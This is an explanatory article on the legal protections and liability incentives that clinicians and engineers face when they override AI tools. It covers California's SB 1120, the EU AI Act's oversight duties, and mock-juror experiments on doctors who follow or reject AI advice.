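Health insurers use software to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary and therefore whether to pay for it. California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, prohibits the software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified clinician may make those decisions, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances and the treating doctor's recommendation. A similar law in Arizona took effect in July 2026.

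An insurer can formally comply with such a law even if its doctors barely review the claims. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims picked out by a program over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. SB 1120 would make such reviews hard to defend, because nobody could consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, but it sets no minimum time. It also gives the reviewing doctor no special protection if she approves more claims than her employer would like, and it does not apply to a hospital that pressures its own staff to follow a tool.

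Clinicians who override a hospital's AI tool must rely mainly on older laws that do not mention AI. California protects doctors from retaliation for advocating medically appropriate care, and it protects hospital staff who report unsafe care. If a hospital punishes someone within 120 days of such a report, the court presumes retaliation until the hospital shows otherwise. Texas protects nurses who refuse to do something that would breach the nursing rules, provided they give that reason at the time. These laws suit a nurse who is told to give a plainly dangerous dose better than one who thinks an alert is probably wrong. The second nurse might be judged wrong about the patient without having been careless, and the Texas law would then be little help to her.

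In 2023, Lisa Bannon of the Wall Street Journal reported on an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California who received an alert from an AI tool that a patient might have sepsis. The nurse was sure the alert was mistaken because the patient had leukaemia, which can produce a similar blood count. Nurses could override the alert with a doctor's approval, but by her account they faced discipline if they turned out to be wrong. She faced no penalty for following a false alarm. She drew the patient's blood as the protocol required, although this exposed him to a small risk of infection and added to his bill.

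Union contracts could change that calculation. Nurses who went on strike at several large New York City hospitals in early 2026 won what their union described as safeguards on AI. Such a clause protects an individual nurse only if it forbids discipline for overriding the tool in good faith and lets someone outside her chain of command settle the dispute. A promise to consult the union before buying software is also useful, but that consultation happens too early to help with a particular patient.

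### Engineers

Engineers have less professional standing than doctors to lose, or to appeal to when they disagree with an employer, because many of them don't need a licence. In the United States a licensed engineer must approve the plans for a bridge, but most states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers and similar companies from licensing. Software engineers rarely have a licence. The national body that sets the licensing exams dropped its software engineering exam in 2019, after 81 people had taken it in six years.

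Licensed engineers may seal only work done under their own direction. In 2024, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered a hypothetical case in which an engineer used AI to write a report and help draft designs. The board accepted AI-assisted drafting in principle but criticised the engineer for checking the designs too lightly and for putting a client's information into an open tool without permission. A structural engineer can therefore tell an employer that sealing an unchecked AI design would breach the profession's rules, whereas a programmer asked to ship unchecked code can only argue that it would be a bad idea.

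Programmers are seldom personally liable, because injured customers sue the company. They can still be blamed, as when Amazon attributed the December 2025 interruption to "user error". Their main risk is dismissal, and most American employers may dismiss staff for almost any reason. Other companies besides Coinbase have fired people for not using AI. Fortune reported in 2025 that Eric Vaughan, chief executive of the software company IgniteTech, had replaced nearly 80 per cent of his staff in about a year because they were too slow to adopt AI. Vaughan said the technical staff had resisted most.

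Both companies dismissed people for not adopting AI in general, but public reports of an engineer being dismissed for rejecting a particular piece of AI output as unsafe are much harder to find. Such dismissals may be rare, since an engineer can usually rewrite bad code without announcing it. They would also be hard to see from outside, because the employer could record the reason as slow work.

Employees still have some general protections. Many states let them sue if they lose their jobs for refusing to break the law, but no law requires engineers to write code without AI. Federal labour law protects most employees below management who act together over working conditions, so the 1,500 people at Amazon who backed Claude Code were probably better protected than a single engineer who quietly ignores the weekly target.

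### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving a professional legal authority over a tool. It imposes duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems and on the organisations that use them, called deployers. *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of automation bias, and to disregard, override or reverse the system's output or stop the system. *Article 26* requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

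Neither article applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. Systems on the Act's own list of sensitive uses, which includes programs that triage emergency patients or judge employees' performance, must comply from 2 December 2027. For AI that is part of a regulated product, such as many diagnostic devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but the makers and users of those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same regulation weakened a duty that already applied. Employers must now take measures that support staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

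Much of the software that experts argue about falls outside these articles of the EU AI Act, including most coding assistants and programs that draft contracts. Where the articles do apply, their most useful word is "authority". A hospital that let nurses override a triage program but disciplined them for every mistaken override would struggle to show that the nurses had authority. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many companies offer only an organisation chart as proof of oversight. But Article 26 also leaves employers free to organise their own staff, so a hospital may let only one senior doctor override the program. The Act does not explicitly protect people from dismissal for using that power.

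A separate EU law on product liability eases some of the burden of liability on professionals. From 9 December 2026 it treats software as a product, so a patient harmed by a defective program can claim from its maker without proving carelessness. The patient can still sue the doctor or hospital.

### How jurors judge doctors who refuse

Few malpractice cases about AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020, of whom 1,356 passed the comprehension checks. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or an unusual one (4,500 mg). Her doctor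 either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. In every version the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new American participants, German adults, and German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The table shows the average ratings, where a higher score means participants rated the decision as more reasonable.

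| Who judged | AI advised standard dose, doctor gave it | AI advised unusual dose, doctor gave it | AI advised unusual dose, doctor gave standard | AI advised standard dose, doctor gave unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 3.87 |
| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| 248 German doctors | 6.03 | 6.07 | 5.79 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 4.73 |

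The first and third columns both describe doctors who gave the standard dose and whose patients came to harm. They differ only in whether the AI system had agreed. In 2020, its agreement raised the score by 1.22 points, both for these doctors and for those who gave the unusual dose. In the 2023 American sample, it raised the score by 0.42 points in both comparisons. Tacconelli and colleagues rightly say that the pattern held, but by this measure the effect was only about a third as large. The two studies recruited people through different companies, so the smaller effect is not enough to conclude that Americans had become less impressed by AI.

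Tacconelli and colleagues also conclude that when the AI recommends the unusual dose, accepting and rejecting it look equally reasonable, which would leave doctors free to use their judgment. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because they counted two ratings as equivalent if the gap was clearly smaller than half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points for the Americans. The gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice, which they treated as important, was only 0.71. In the 2020 study, the doctor who accepted the unusual dose was rated significantly better than the one who refused it.

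The German doctors were the most lenient judges and the only group to rate a doctor who followed unusual advice about as highly as one who followed standard advice. If court experts think the same way, a doctor who gives five times the normal dose on a program's advice may be fairly safe in a German court. But these participants worked at four university hospitals and answered an online survey about one invented patient, whereas a court expert would read the whole file.

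Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment published in March 2026. In it, 282 mock jurors read about a patient who suffered permanent brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed that an AI program had correctly flagged. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after the program had flagged it, and in the other the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the program's result. Nearly 75 per cent of jurors found against the radiologist who read the scan once, and 53 per cent against the one who read it twice. The same team had previously found that jurors were easier on a radiologist who agreed with the program, and on one who overruled it if the jurors learned how often it made mistakes.

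These verdicts come from people who read a short story alone, without hearing witnesses or arguing with other jurors. Most real claims settle, although lawyers settle them with a jury's likely verdict in mind. In the stories, as in real lawsuits, somebody has been hurt. Patients don't sue doctors whose overrides saved them, so only the overrides that went badly reach court.

### Does blame make people check?

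Suppose a doctor thinks that a patient has a 4 per cent chance of harm if the doctor follows the tool and a 3 per cent chance if the doctor overrides it. The patient is better off with the override. Now suppose, using invented figures, that a court would hold the doctor liable for 40 per cent of the harms from following the tool and 60 per cent of the harms from overriding it.

*Risk of liability if she follows: 0.04 × 0.40 = 1.6 per cent*

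*Risk of liability if she overrides: 0.03 × 0.60 = 1.8 per cent*

With these figures, a doctor who thinks only of the lawsuit will follow the tool unless overriding it cuts the patient's risk of harm by more than a third. Tobia and colleagues also distinguish the chance of harm from the chance of blame once harm has happened. They add that a doctor who is confident enough that the advice is wrong should not let the chance of blame outweigh the chance of harm.

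The incentive can also affect care when no treatment goes wrong. A radiologist who doubts a program's flag can order another scan to be safe. Grayson Baird, who worked on the brain-scan experiment, says the consequences of disagreeing with AI are so serious that radiologists have reasons not to, and that patients face anxiety and extra tests as a result. Some doctors, however, fear being blamed for trusting a tool. A psychiatrist quoted in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected that a psychiatrist who relied on the machine would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide. European radiologists disagree about who should bear the blame. In a survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility when AI led to harm, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

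Accountability can improve how well people check automated tools. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than the others, which suggests that it matters what people are held accountable for. MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), based on work with more than fifty companies, treats AI as a moral hazard because workers can use it to produce something impressive without understanding it. It suggests holding workers to account, testing them with planted errors and rewarding those who notice them.

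Holding professionals responsible for checking an AI tool's output is less effective when nobody has allowed for the effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. A lawyer who has to check forty citations before a five o'clock deadline is in the same position, even if the rules clearly hold her responsible.

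The brain-scan experiment suggests that jurors will reward checking as well as agreement with the machine. But one of its researchers told AJMC (2026) that reading every scan twice takes longer, and a hospital that bought the program to get through more scans may not want to allow the extra time. If the schedule allows for only one reading, the radiologist cannot read twice, yet in a lawsuit she would be asked why she looked only once. A court could also apply the English judges' approach to managing partners by asking the hospital how many scans it had expected her to read that day.
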